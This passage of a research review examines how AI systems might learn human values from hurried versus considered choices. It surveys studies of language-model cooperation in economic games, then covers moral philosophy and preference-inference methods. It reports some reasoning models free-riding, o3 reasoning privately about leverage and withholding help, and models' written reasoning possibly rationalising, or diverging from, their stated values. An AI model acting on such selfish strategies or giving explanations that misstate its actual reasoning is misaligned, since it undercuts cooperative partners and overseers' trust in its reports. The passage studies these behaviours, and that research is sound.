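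Only the last row compares a model with itself, and it shows small drops in both games. The models in the other pairs may differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so those pairs isolate the effect of reasoning less well. Reasoning did make Claude less generous in the dictator game, where the share it gave away fell from 41% to 32%. DeepSeek-V3 is also an exception, because it mostly refused to cooperate even without reasoning.

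The researchers also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four that played ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4os earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1s earned 740. These figures seem to be each group's combined gain over its starting points, since each contribution of 100 points adds 100 to the total and all 40 possible contributions would add 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed somewhat more, and groups with two of each ended up cooperating less than half the time.

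### Repeated games and sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and one where they could not. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

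| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning effort** | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The paper's main result is that reasoning models become free-riders, and o1-mini did contribute a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. It also earned less at higher effort, probably because it punished more. It gave 0.22 punishments per reward at low effort and 0.88 at high effort.

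The same model, o3-mini, was far more selfish when it could gain nothing from being generous. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) report that it almost never cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas and trust games played only once. One explanation is that o3-mini contributes when doing so might benefit it later or avert punishment, which is strategic cooperation in Rand's terms. The two experiments also used different prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

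### How 2026 studies change the picture

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the number in advance. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three pairs of models provide direct evidence on how reasoning relates to cooperation.

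| Model | Cooperation without thinking | Cooperation with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| **DeepSeek (V3 and R1)** | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Thinking improved all three pairs' scores in games of strategic depth, such as guessing what other players will guess. But it hardly changed cooperation in two pairs and only slightly raised it in the third. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than a third of the time in these mostly repeated games, although it never contributed in Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods game.

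The differences between developers were much larger. Anthropic's models cooperated between 39% and 72% of the time, Google's between 8% and 57%, and OpenAI's between 1.5% and 54%. Affonso concludes that a model's developer is a better predictor of cooperation than its reasoning ability or size, but supports this only with averages and overlapping ranges. Cooperation also changed greatly between versions from the same developer. It fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

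Some of the spread in cooperation rates comes from differences in the models' opponents. Nine of the most capable models played only against simple programmed strategies, while the other sixteen also played one another. Many models respond to what their opponent does. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. But the difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, because that model cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

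*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) found no general decline in cooperation from older, non-reasoning models to newer reasoning models. The models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against programmed opponents. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 cooperated in 57% of rounds and GPT-4o in 43%. The reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all cooperated in between 52% and 57%.

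The reasoning models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous opponent, which rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, but in only 18% with an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. *SODE* (2026) also found that reasoning models distinguished between generous and extortionate opponents more sharply than other models did. In the last round against a generous opponent, when nobody could retaliate, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3's choice depended on the opponent's reputation and facial expression.

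De Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does, so even a selfish player who understands the game should always cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying an uncooperative opponent, while the reasoning models cooperated every time. The reasoning models still cooperated almost every time with their thinking effort set to the minimum, so the improvement may come partly from how developers trained them, and not just from reasoning during the game. The reasoning models also had to explain every choice, which the older ones did not do in the main experiment.

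Models that choose without writing any reasoning don't always cooperate either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models this way and varied how many past rounds they could see. In one game, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history and 25% of the time with 80 past rounds, while Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, however many rounds it could see.

In these experiments, reasoning lowered cooperation in one-shot games, drastically in some models from 2024 and early 2025 but barely in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In repeated games, its effect was small or went in different directions. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out which choice serves its goal, so the effect depends on the game and the goal. Varying thinking effort in a single current model across both types of game would test this directly.

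### Why written reasoning is not human deliberation

GPT-4o's quick contribution can look like intuition, and o1's slower refusal like deliberation. GPT-4o answered in about 2 seconds on average and o1 in about 26. Li and Shirado took their title from the 2012 paper on hurried people, and that paper's result is still disputed. De Melo and colleagues use the labels System 1 and System 2, but only as a metaphor.

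Giving a person more time to decide doesn't change their upbringing or motives, but comparing GPT-4o with o1 is more like comparing two people who grew up in different homes. Even switching on thinking within a single model does more than add time, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. How a model reasons about a game may reflect the kind of reasoning that earned rewards during that training. Li and Shirado speculate that these techniques carry over a competitive tendency from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

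The models' cooperative default may also have a different origin from people's habits. Li and Shirado suggest that it comes from training on human feedback that favours prosocial answers. If so, GPT-4o's contribution is closer to a stated judgement that raters approved than to a habit that benefited the person who formed it. The points are also worth nothing to the model, so contributing them isn't a sacrifice in the way that contributing $4 is for a human player.

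A model's written steps can influence its choice, since it produces the final answer from everything written so far, but they may not describe how it reached that answer. De Melo and colleagues caution that a model's explanations may be rationalisations. In a task where agents could help others without losing anything, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) counted 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" in the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever wrote about withholding help, but it also did badly because it wasn't competent at the task. The reasoning alone would therefore have been a poor guide to which models would work well together.

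### Predicting people and adopting their values

A developer can also train a model directly on records of human choices, but must decide whether the model should predict what people do or act on what they value. Centaur, which Binz and co-authors introduced in 2025, is designed to predict. They fine-tuned an existing language model, which means they trained it further, on data from many psychology experiments. Lu and colleagues explain that Centaur's purpose is to emulate human behaviour across many kinds of task. If it predicts that a player will keep the money and the player does, the prediction is a success, whether or not anyone approves of the choice.

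Suppose players give 50% of their money under a deadline and 45% after a delay. Both figures are correct, and a model that predicts players' choices can learn both if it knows the time rule. But an agent with money to contribute or keep has to act on one figure or some mixture of the two, and the prediction task doesn't determine which.

Training a model to give answers that people approve of can make it worse at predicting what people will do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version, trained further, typically on example answers and human preferences. The researchers gave each model the record of a game up to the point where a real person had to choose, and measured the probability it assigned to each option.

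The data included 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The base model's predictions correlated better with the human choices than the other model's did in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received identical plain-text prompts, the base model still did better about five times as often as it did worse, so prompt format doesn't explain the result.

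In one-shot games the pattern reversed, and aligned models won about four times as often as they lost. They also did better at predicting choices between lotteries, and even choices in the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment pushes a model towards predicting behaviour that people endorse, which works when people follow the norm but fails once they have a history of favours and grudges.

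"Normative" here can mean either the kind, fair answers that raters presumably favour or the choices that game theory prescribes. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. The study therefore gives clearer evidence that aligned models expect textbook behaviour than that they expect kindness. Either way, a developer who uses an ordinary chatbot to simulate human players should check the results against real choices, especially in games with more than one round.

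### Fine-tuning on calculated choices

Developers can also specify a model's values directly instead of training it on human choices. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 examples from prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other sees that move. They used a formula to calculate the correct choice in every example. Human behavior affected these choices only through an assumption, taken from an earlier experiment, about how often the other player would cooperate.

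The self-interested agent maximises its own expected payoff. The moral agent asks, in addition, what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy, an idea based on Kant's ethics. Its utility is

(1 − κ) × expected payoff + κ × payoff if both players act alike,

and Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5.

In a simpler version, both players choose at once. Each gets 65 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. Suppose the agent expects the other player to cooperate 30% of the time.

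| | Expected payoff | Payoff if both act alike | Moral agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 26.5 | 65 | 45.75 |
| **Defect** | 44.5 | 25 | 34.75 |

The self-interested agent defects because 44.5 is more than 26.5, and the moral agent cooperates because 45.75 is more than 34.75.

Training changed the models' behaviour a great deal. When the first player had cooperated, ordinary GPT-4o cooperated in return 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people in the earlier experiment. The moral agent did so 89% of the time and the self-interested agent never did. The two agents also behaved differently in a simulated market with two competing firms, where the moral agent set lower prices.

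The agents didn't fully learn the formulas, though. The self-interested agent always cooperated when it moved first, even though its stated beliefs about the other player implied that defecting was more profitable. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many of its training examples happened to favour cooperating first. When they estimated κ from the agents' behaviour, they got 0.41 for the moral agent, fairly close to the intended 0.5, but 0.17 for the self-interested agent, which should have had 0. Ordinary GPT-4o had 0.05, so by this measure training moved the self-interested agent further from its target.

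This approach makes the developer's choice of values explicit, while a model trained on human choices learns the mix of values, habits and mistakes that produced them. It doesn't show how well training on 400 real choices would work, since people are less consistent than a formula.

### Whether reasoning brings actions closer to stated values

A model that states good values may still act on others. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning reduces this mismatch, using 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each one, a model first stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. It then gave advice, either immediately or after writing four reasoning steps. Another model judged which values the advice had supported.

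The table shows how closely stated values and advice agree in 500 of the situations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels would score about 0.3.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning reduced the match in three models and improved it in one. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning, then left them out of its advice.

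The low overall scores are less alarming than they look because Rakshit and colleagues counted any value the advice didn't address as neutral. If a model's goal was to encourage benevolence but its advice was short and practical, it would count as inconsistent. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what fits into a reply. The drop after reasoning is harder to explain this way, unless reasoning also made the advice narrower.

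Correcting the final advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. When other models checked GPT-4o's advice against its stated values and rewrote it up to twice, the score rose from 0.451 to 0.577. Correcting only the reasoning gave 0.444. The automated scores favour the rewriting system because it used the same judge that produced them, but human evaluators who didn't know which version was which also preferred the rewritten advice about two thirds of the time.

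These "actions" are pieces of advice, and the model gives up nothing by offering them. In the terms used for people, the study therefore compares general statements with particular ones. Asking a model how much a player should contribute and then having it play would be closer to the cooperation experiments.

### Training on hurried and unhurried players

No study seems to have trained matched models on hurried and unhurried human choices about cooperation. The closest is *Predicting human cooperation* (2024), which uses a drift-diffusion model to simulate how often people would cooperate if they had at most three, four or five seconds. Its hurried choices are simulated rather than made by people under a deadline.

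The experiment would be simple to set up. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on choices players made under time pressure and another on the same number of choices made after a forced delay, then have both copies play new games. They would need several copies for each condition, because two copies can differ by chance. They would also need a great many players, because time pressure probably changes average cooperation very little.

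How researchers clean the data could matter more than the deadline. In the replication across 21 laboratories, leaving out people who had broken the time rule was enough to create a ten-point gap in giving between hurried and unhurried participants. If researchers removed late answers before training, a model trained on the hurried choices would probably be more generous, even if hurrying had changed nobody's choice.

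## Arguments for learning values from quick choices, considered judgements or both

The developer of an AI that acts for people needs to know which of those people's choices are better evidence of what they value. Deadlines seem to have very little effect on how much people cooperate on average, but a person's quick choice can still conflict with their later judgement.

Suppose a woman running for a train gives $20 to a charity collector, and that evening says she wishes she hadn't. She wants an AI assistant to handle such requests for her. The assistant could learn from the gift, the regret or both.

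### Quick choices and knowledge people can't explain

A choice that costs money, like the donor's $20 gift, is harder to fake than a statement that costs nothing, like her regret. This is a reason to prefer paid choices to statements, but not fast choices to slow ones, because she would have paid the same $20 if she had thought for ten minutes before giving.

Speed may also help because a hurried person has less time to work out what would make a good impression. But a deadline won't help if people have learned to automatically do what others approve of. The donor may have paid because she immediately felt embarrassed at the thought of refusing someone face to face.

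A better argument for quick choices is that they may draw on knowledge people can't put into words. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that our emotional reactions come from a flexible learning system rather than fixed reflexes. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, compares moral learning to learning a language. Children learn to speak with little explicit teaching, by listening for months and forming expectations about what comes next. People may learn to assess social situations in a similar way, and be just as unable to state the rules.

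Railton's *Moral Learning* (2017) explored this with anonymous polls in ethics classes. Students usually had 10 to 30 seconds to vote on ways to save five workers from a runaway trolley, each of which would kill one other person. They also said whether they would trust a friend more or less for doing it.

| Way of saving the five workers | Students who said to do it | Students who would trust the friend less |
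|---|---|---|
| **Pull a lever that sends the trolley towards one worker** | 85% | 18% |
| **Wave the five off the track, which also leads one worker onto it** | 87% | 13% |
| **Push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley** | 41% | 78% |
| **Beckon a large man onto the track to stop the trolley** | 42% | 79% |

Waving and beckoning are almost the same gesture, and neither is violent, but students judged them very differently. Railton suggests that the students were picturing what kind of person could do such a thing. Studies he cites support this. They found that people who would push the man score higher on psychopathy scales. Most people can't give a clear rationale for their verdicts on such cases, so a developer who collected only explanations would miss the information in those verdicts.

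The polls are informal evidence. Only about 40 students answered each question, and they could see how the class had voted on earlier ones. They also gave quick judgements about imaginary emergencies rather than making paid choices.

Railton's account of cooperation applies more directly to the $4 game. An infant who refused to trust anyone without proof would never have the experiences that show whom to trust. Toddlers help strangers finish a task without being promised a reward, and share what they gain from working together. Adults who cooperate first also find out who will cooperate in return. On this view, a hurried player who contributes is following a policy that works well in ordinary life.

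### When a habit no longer fits

However, a good policy can fail in a new setting. Railton gives the example of someone who flips the light switch on the way down to the cellar to replace the burned-out bulb. The habit has always worked, and the person repeats it despite knowing it is useless this time. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, giving to others in an anonymous one-shot game is the same kind of mistake.

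Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, sets out when such habits deserve trust. Greene, who also co-wrote the 2012 paper on hurried cooperation, describes rats that learn to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, a rat that has eaten its fill will keep pressing the lever, although it no longer wants the food. It has attached a value to the action itself, without connecting it to the result.

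According to Greene, people need experience of cases representative of those they will face, and feedback that matches their values, to acquire good intuitions. People usually have both in everyday life within a group, where the main moral problem is to balance their own interests against everyone else's. They are less likely to have good feedback about disputes between groups, since each group may reward its members for siding with it.

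A developer can check whether the AI will act in the kind of setting where people acquired the habit behind their quick choices. If the hurried player's generosity is a habit from daily life, it may be a mistake in the one-shot game but a good guide for an AI that will work with the same colleagues every day. The careful player's decision to keep the money would be a worse guide for that AI, because it depends on the players never meeting again.

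Greene also argues more broadly that people should trust conscious reasoning over automatic reactions when a moral problem is unfamiliar. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, partly because we often don't know which experiences shaped an intuition and so can't tell whether they were adequate. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, add that many cognitive scientists reject Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgement on empirical grounds.

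The narrower point about representative experience would hold even if people used a single mental process for everything, because anyone who learns from unrepresentative cases can learn the wrong lesson. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* likewise argues that philosophers aren't entitled to rely on moral intuitions without saying why they are trustworthy, even if those intuitions come from a sophisticated learning process.

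Quick choices also contain more random error, and some come from players who misunderstood the rules. Collecting more choices doesn't help when a shared misunderstanding or a misplaced habit pushes many people in the same direction.

If the donor has often given to collectors and been glad she did, her quick gift is good evidence that she wants to help, and the assistant has a reason to keep giving. But the gift is much weaker evidence of what she values if she learned to be polite among friends and has now met a professional fundraiser who takes advantage of politeness.

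### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls wanted moral theory to start from judgements that people make under good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also allowed philosophers to set aside hesitant judgements.

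Plenty of time is not enough to meet these conditions. The donor is calmer in the evening than she was at the station, but she has a stake in the answer because she would like her $20 back. Her view of whether a stranger should have given in the same circumstances might come closer to a considered judgement than her regret does. A player who thinks for an hour about whether to keep $4 also has a stake, so the decision is not a considered judgement in Rawls's sense.

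In reflective equilibrium, considered judgements are only the starting point. A person looks for principles that fit their judgements, and when the two conflict, revises whichever seems less convincing. The donor's regret might lead her to the principle that she should give only to charities she has researched. But she also thinks it would be right to buy a meal for a hungry stranger without doing any research. She could give up that judgement, or change the principle to say that she should do research first when the help can wait.

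Rawls favoured a wide version of reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant facts from other fields. The donor would look at evidence about what charities achieve and the psychology of being asked for money in public. The best case for learning from considered judgements is that this process lets her correct mistakes, give reasons that other people can check, and end up with a view she endorses. An AI could also apply her revised principle to requests she has never received, which it couldn't do reliably from a single regret.

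However, Rawls's filter for confidence can remove useful judgements. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who is also drawn somewhat towards equality but isn't sure of it. If they discard their hesitant judgements before they start reflecting, they lose the ones that might have changed their mind. A developer who drops every hesitant or inconsistent answer could make the same mistake. The filter may also remove many slow answers, since people often take longer when they are torn.

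### Reasons that people find afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often reach a moral verdict first and look for reasons afterwards. Railton describes Haidt's best-known example, in which an adult brother and sister decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer. Most people say this was wrong and mention birth defects or damage to the family, though the story rules out both. Many keep their verdict after admitting they can't defend it.

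This seems to count against learning from considered judgements, because extra time may only help people produce better excuses for their verdicts. But a verdict may be sounder than the reasons people give for it. Greene reports Railton's reply that the siblings took a reckless risk with their relationship, even though it happened to turn out well. People may have sensed the danger without being able to name it.

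A developer shouldn't assume that someone's stated reason is the one that moved them, but can test it by changing the case. If a donor says she regrets a gift because the charity is inefficient, the developer can ask whether she would also regret giving to an efficient one. If she would, inefficiency was not the main reason.

Reflection can also leave mistakes in place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one study found that the order and wording of questions affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Greene argues that people who deliberate over good and bad intuitions may settle on a compromise between them. To do better, they need some understanding of which intuitions are likely to be wrong.

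People with more time can also think harder about which answer sounds best. Anonymity should reduce this problem, and so should giving the answer real consequences, for example by asking a donor to set a monthly giving limit that her bank will enforce.

Differences in who has time to reflect are harder to correct for. Suppose half of a population has free evenings and the other half works two jobs, and a rule is supported by 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. The true level of support is 60%, but a long survey that only the first group finishes will show 80%. Paying people for their time would reduce this gap. Some philosophers ask the public only for judgements about particular cases and work out the principles themselves. That takes less of people's time, but participants can't revise their judgements in light of the principles.

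### Ideal advisors

Some theories of well-being avoid the limits of real reflection by imagining a person without those limits. In Railton's version, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want their actual self to want. The words "their actual self" matter because the ideal version might have tastes that are useless to the real one. If the donor on the train knew everything, she might love advanced mathematics, but that wouldn't make an evening of equations good for her as she is.

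The philosopher David Sobel raised several objections to such theories in 1994. To compare two lives, the advisor has to know what each is like from the inside. But people who have lived differently may value the same life differently, so the advisor may have no single point of view from which to compare them. Some lives also depend on not knowing about the alternatives, so the advisor would have to live each one, forget it before starting the next and then remember them all at once. We have no reason to think that anyone would judge well after that. An advisor who knew this much might also find ordinary human life too limited to be worth living.

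These objections are serious for a theory that defines a person's good as whatever the ideal advisor would want, but they matter less to someone who uses better-informed judgements as evidence. A developer can't construct the donor's ideal advisor, but can tell the donor how the charity spends its money and ask her again. If that changes her mind, the assistant has learned something about her values.

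### What pays one player and what rule should hold for everyone

Slow responses about cooperation can give an AI conflicting evidence about people's values. If the social heuristics hypothesis is right, players who think longer in a one-shot game tend to keep more money. But when people think carefully about how everyone should play, they may say that all players should contribute. An AI could then learn selfishness from slow choices and fairness from slow statements, even if both came from the same people.

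Much of the conflict disappears once we separate two questions that a careful player can ask. One is what pays that player, and in the $4 game the answer is to keep everything. The other is what rule all four people should follow. If each of them contributes c dollars, the total is 4c, and each person earns

4 − c + 4c/2 = 4 + c.

If everyone follows the same rule, each extra dollar they all give leaves each of them a dollar better off. So "I earn most by keeping my money" and "everyone should give everything" are both correct, and someone can believe both without being confused or dishonest. A developer who pools the two kinds of answer without recording which question each one answers would train the AI on a mixture that doesn't answer either question.

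The point of view people take can greatly affect their judgements, as it did among Railton's students. Only 38% first said that a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if this would kill its passenger. At the next class, Railton asked whose position they had imagined themselves in, and 66% said the passenger's. Railton then repeated the original question, and 57% said the car should swerve, rising to 63% a week later. Railton attributes the change to students beginning to think about which rule a society of drivers and pedestrians should adopt.

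The change of perspective probably wasn't the only reason the students' opinions shifted. They had seen one another's answers, so some may have followed the majority, and they had had time to think. Support for pushing the man off the footbridge also rose, from 41% to 56% by the end of term, although opinion about the car moved further and faster.

Support for a rule doesn't always show a concern for fairness. In the $4 game, a selfish player would also vote to make everyone contribute everything, because each player would earn $8 instead of $4. A game with unequal players would be a better test. Suppose one player starts with $20 and the other three with $4 each. If everyone contributes everything, the project doubles $32 to $64 and pays each player $16. The rich player ends up with $4 less than if nobody had contributed, so a rich player who votes for the rule is giving up money for the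 others. If the vote is binding, it is also a paid choice.

Rawls used a thought experiment, the original position, to remove this kind of self-interest. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) describes how people in this position choose their society's principles without knowing their own class, race, talents or religion. Yet even people who set self-interest aside can choose different rules. Suppose one rule gives three people $10 and the fourth $2, while another gives all four $7. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would get $8 on average from the first rule and $7 from the second. The economist John Harsanyi's approach of maximising the expected benefit favours the first rule, while Rawls's priority for the worst off favours the second.

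Even people who agree on the rule must decide what to do when others break it. A player who contributes $4 alone ends up with $2, while the three who keep their money end up with $6 each. Someone may therefore believe that everyone should contribute but keep their own money because they expect the others to keep theirs. An experimenter can check this by asking players how much they would give at each possible level of contribution by the others. If they would match generous partners, their slow choice to keep the money reflects pessimism about the others more than selfishness.

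What an AI should learn depends on its job. An assistant that manages one player's money needs to learn which choices earn that player money and which rules the player wants to respect. If the AI instead sets contributions for the whole group, it needs to learn what rule the members would accept.

### Learning from the disagreement

A developer who collects both quick choices and considered judgements can learn from conflicts between them. There could be several explanations for why the donor gave and then regretted it, and the assistant should learn something different from each.

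| Why she regrets the gift | What the assistant could learn |
|---|---|
| **The charity spends most of its money on advertising** | She wants to help but was missing a fact, so check charities first |
| **Her rent was due that week** | She is happy to give when she can afford it |
| **The collector made her feel trapped** | The gift was a way to escape, so don't treat it as generosity |
| **She often gives, regrets it and then gives again** | She is torn, so agree on a budget with her in advance |

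Someone who learned only from the gift would miss all these distinctions, and someone who learned only from "I wish I hadn't" might conclude in every case that she doesn't want to give.

Greene recommends a similar approach to moral theory, which he calls "double-wide" reflective equilibrium. He thinks people should weigh their principles and judgements together with scientific findings about how they came to hold them. A developer could apply this by recording how long each person had to answer, what they knew, what was at stake and whether they were answering for themselves or for everyone. These records would show which explanations of a conflict between answers are plausible, though not which answer is right.

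A developer who chooses between people's quick and considered answers may simply keep whichever one they like, since anyone can call a quick choice a misplaced habit or a considered judgement a rationalisation. The philosopher Peter Singer made a similar complaint about wide reflective equilibrium, which he called close to vacuous because it can absorb almost any objection. The developer can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what would count as an error. For example, they could always follow the later answer when someone has learned that they were misinformed, but not when that person has merely had longer to think.

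Some conflicts won't go away, and an average can hide them. If half of a group thinks players should contribute everything and the other half thinks they should contribute nothing, an AI that recommends 50% matches nobody's view. Neuman warns that language models may produce a polished compromise that conceals several incompatible views. The same can happen within one person. If the donor is torn between giving $20 and giving nothing, always giving $10 may suit her less than either.

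Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences shouldn't be the basic target of alignment. They reject the view that an aligned AI is one that satisfies a person's preferences, or the combined preferences of many people, as fully as possible. That approach handles changing and antisocial preferences poorly, and it is hard to infer what people want from what they do. They propose aligning an AI with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate.

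In the donor's case, the AI would then aim to do what a good financial assistant ought to do, rather than follow her impulse to give or her later wish to have the money back. That might include keeping to her budget, warning her about dubious charities and asking before it makes an unusual gift. Her choices and judgements would still matter, because the assistant couldn't do any of this well without knowing what she cares about.

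This doesn't remove the need to decide how much weight quick and considered answers should get, because people have to negotiate the standards and will do so mostly by stating judgements. They may say what sounds good, and those with the most free time may have the most influence. They may also agree to rules they later find they can't live with. If most users keep overriding an assistant that makes them wait a day before donating, their quick choices are a reason to reconsider the rule.

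## Methods for combining fast and slow data that conflict

A player might contribute all $4 when hurried but keep it when given time to think. The data don't show which choice, if either, was a mistake. Each choice depends on both what the person values and how well they act on those values, but a developer sees only the choice. To separate values from mistakes, the developer has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

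### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing more behaviour doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Here are two descriptions of someone who contributes everything:

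- The player wants the group to earn as much as possible and always picks the best option for that goal.
- The player wants the group to earn as little as possible and always picks the worst option for that goal.

Both descriptions predict the same choice in this game and in every other game. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. This holds even if an AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

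Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices is not enough to identify what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that three useless explanations are about as simple as any can be. In the first, the person values nothing and just behaves this way. In the second, the person values doing exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. In the third, the person values the opposite and always fails.

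A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but don't prove it. They did prove that reversing both the values and the planner in a realistic explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so a developer can't use simplicity to determine even whether someone likes or hates an outcome.

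People still manage to judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that people didn't get these beliefs from observation alone. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

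Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. A developer who believes her assumes that people usually know what they want and say so. Methods that estimate preferences from response times rely on the assumption that speed reflects the strength of a preference. Any method should therefore be judged by whether its assumptions suit the choice at hand.

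### Learning from people who give in to temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) assume that people make certain kinds of mistake. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They may also be drawn to immediate rewards, taking $100 now over $110 tomorrow but preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The researchers' program calculates how likely each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and weaknesses would be to produce the observed choices, and from that how probable each combination is.

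In their main example, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. The shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe passes a Donut Store. Someone who prefers the cafe but doesn't foresee the temptation takes this route and ends up eating donuts, while someone who foresees it takes a longer route to the cafe. The detour is evidence that the person prefers the cafe, because someone who simply preferred donuts would have no reason to make it.

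The researchers then gave the program three lunch choices by the same person, two at the Donut Store and one at the cafe after a detour. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the cafe. A version that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as a random error. Of 50 people who saw the same three choices, 54% said the person prefers the cafe.

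Both figures are close to an even split, and the margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so the example is weak evidence about this person's taste. But it shows how one revealing choice can outweigh two ordinary ones. Observers' conclusions also depend on what else they know. When Evans and colleagues showed people a single walk and said nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, they gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences as explanations more often than temptation.

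The same reasoning could apply to giving. If a woman usually gives to charity collectors but crosses the street when she sees one in time, her detours suggest that she gives under pressure. A model that only counts gifts would miss this. But the researchers built into the method the assumption that her real preference is whatever she would value without the pull of the moment.

### Two systems with different rewards

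Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models a person as two systems with separate rewards. System 1 stands for intuition and system 2 for deliberation. System 2 makes the final choice, but pays a cost for overruling system 1. The value of an option is

system 2's reward − ψ × (system 1's highest available reward − system 1's reward from this option),

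where ψ is the difficulty of self-control.

Suppose a dieter can have a donut or a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and the kale is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. Choosing the donut takes no self-control, so its value is what it is worth to system 2, −1. Choosing the kale does take self-control, which reduces its value from 1 to 1 − ψ. The dieter chooses the kale if ψ is below 2 and the donut if ψ is above 2.

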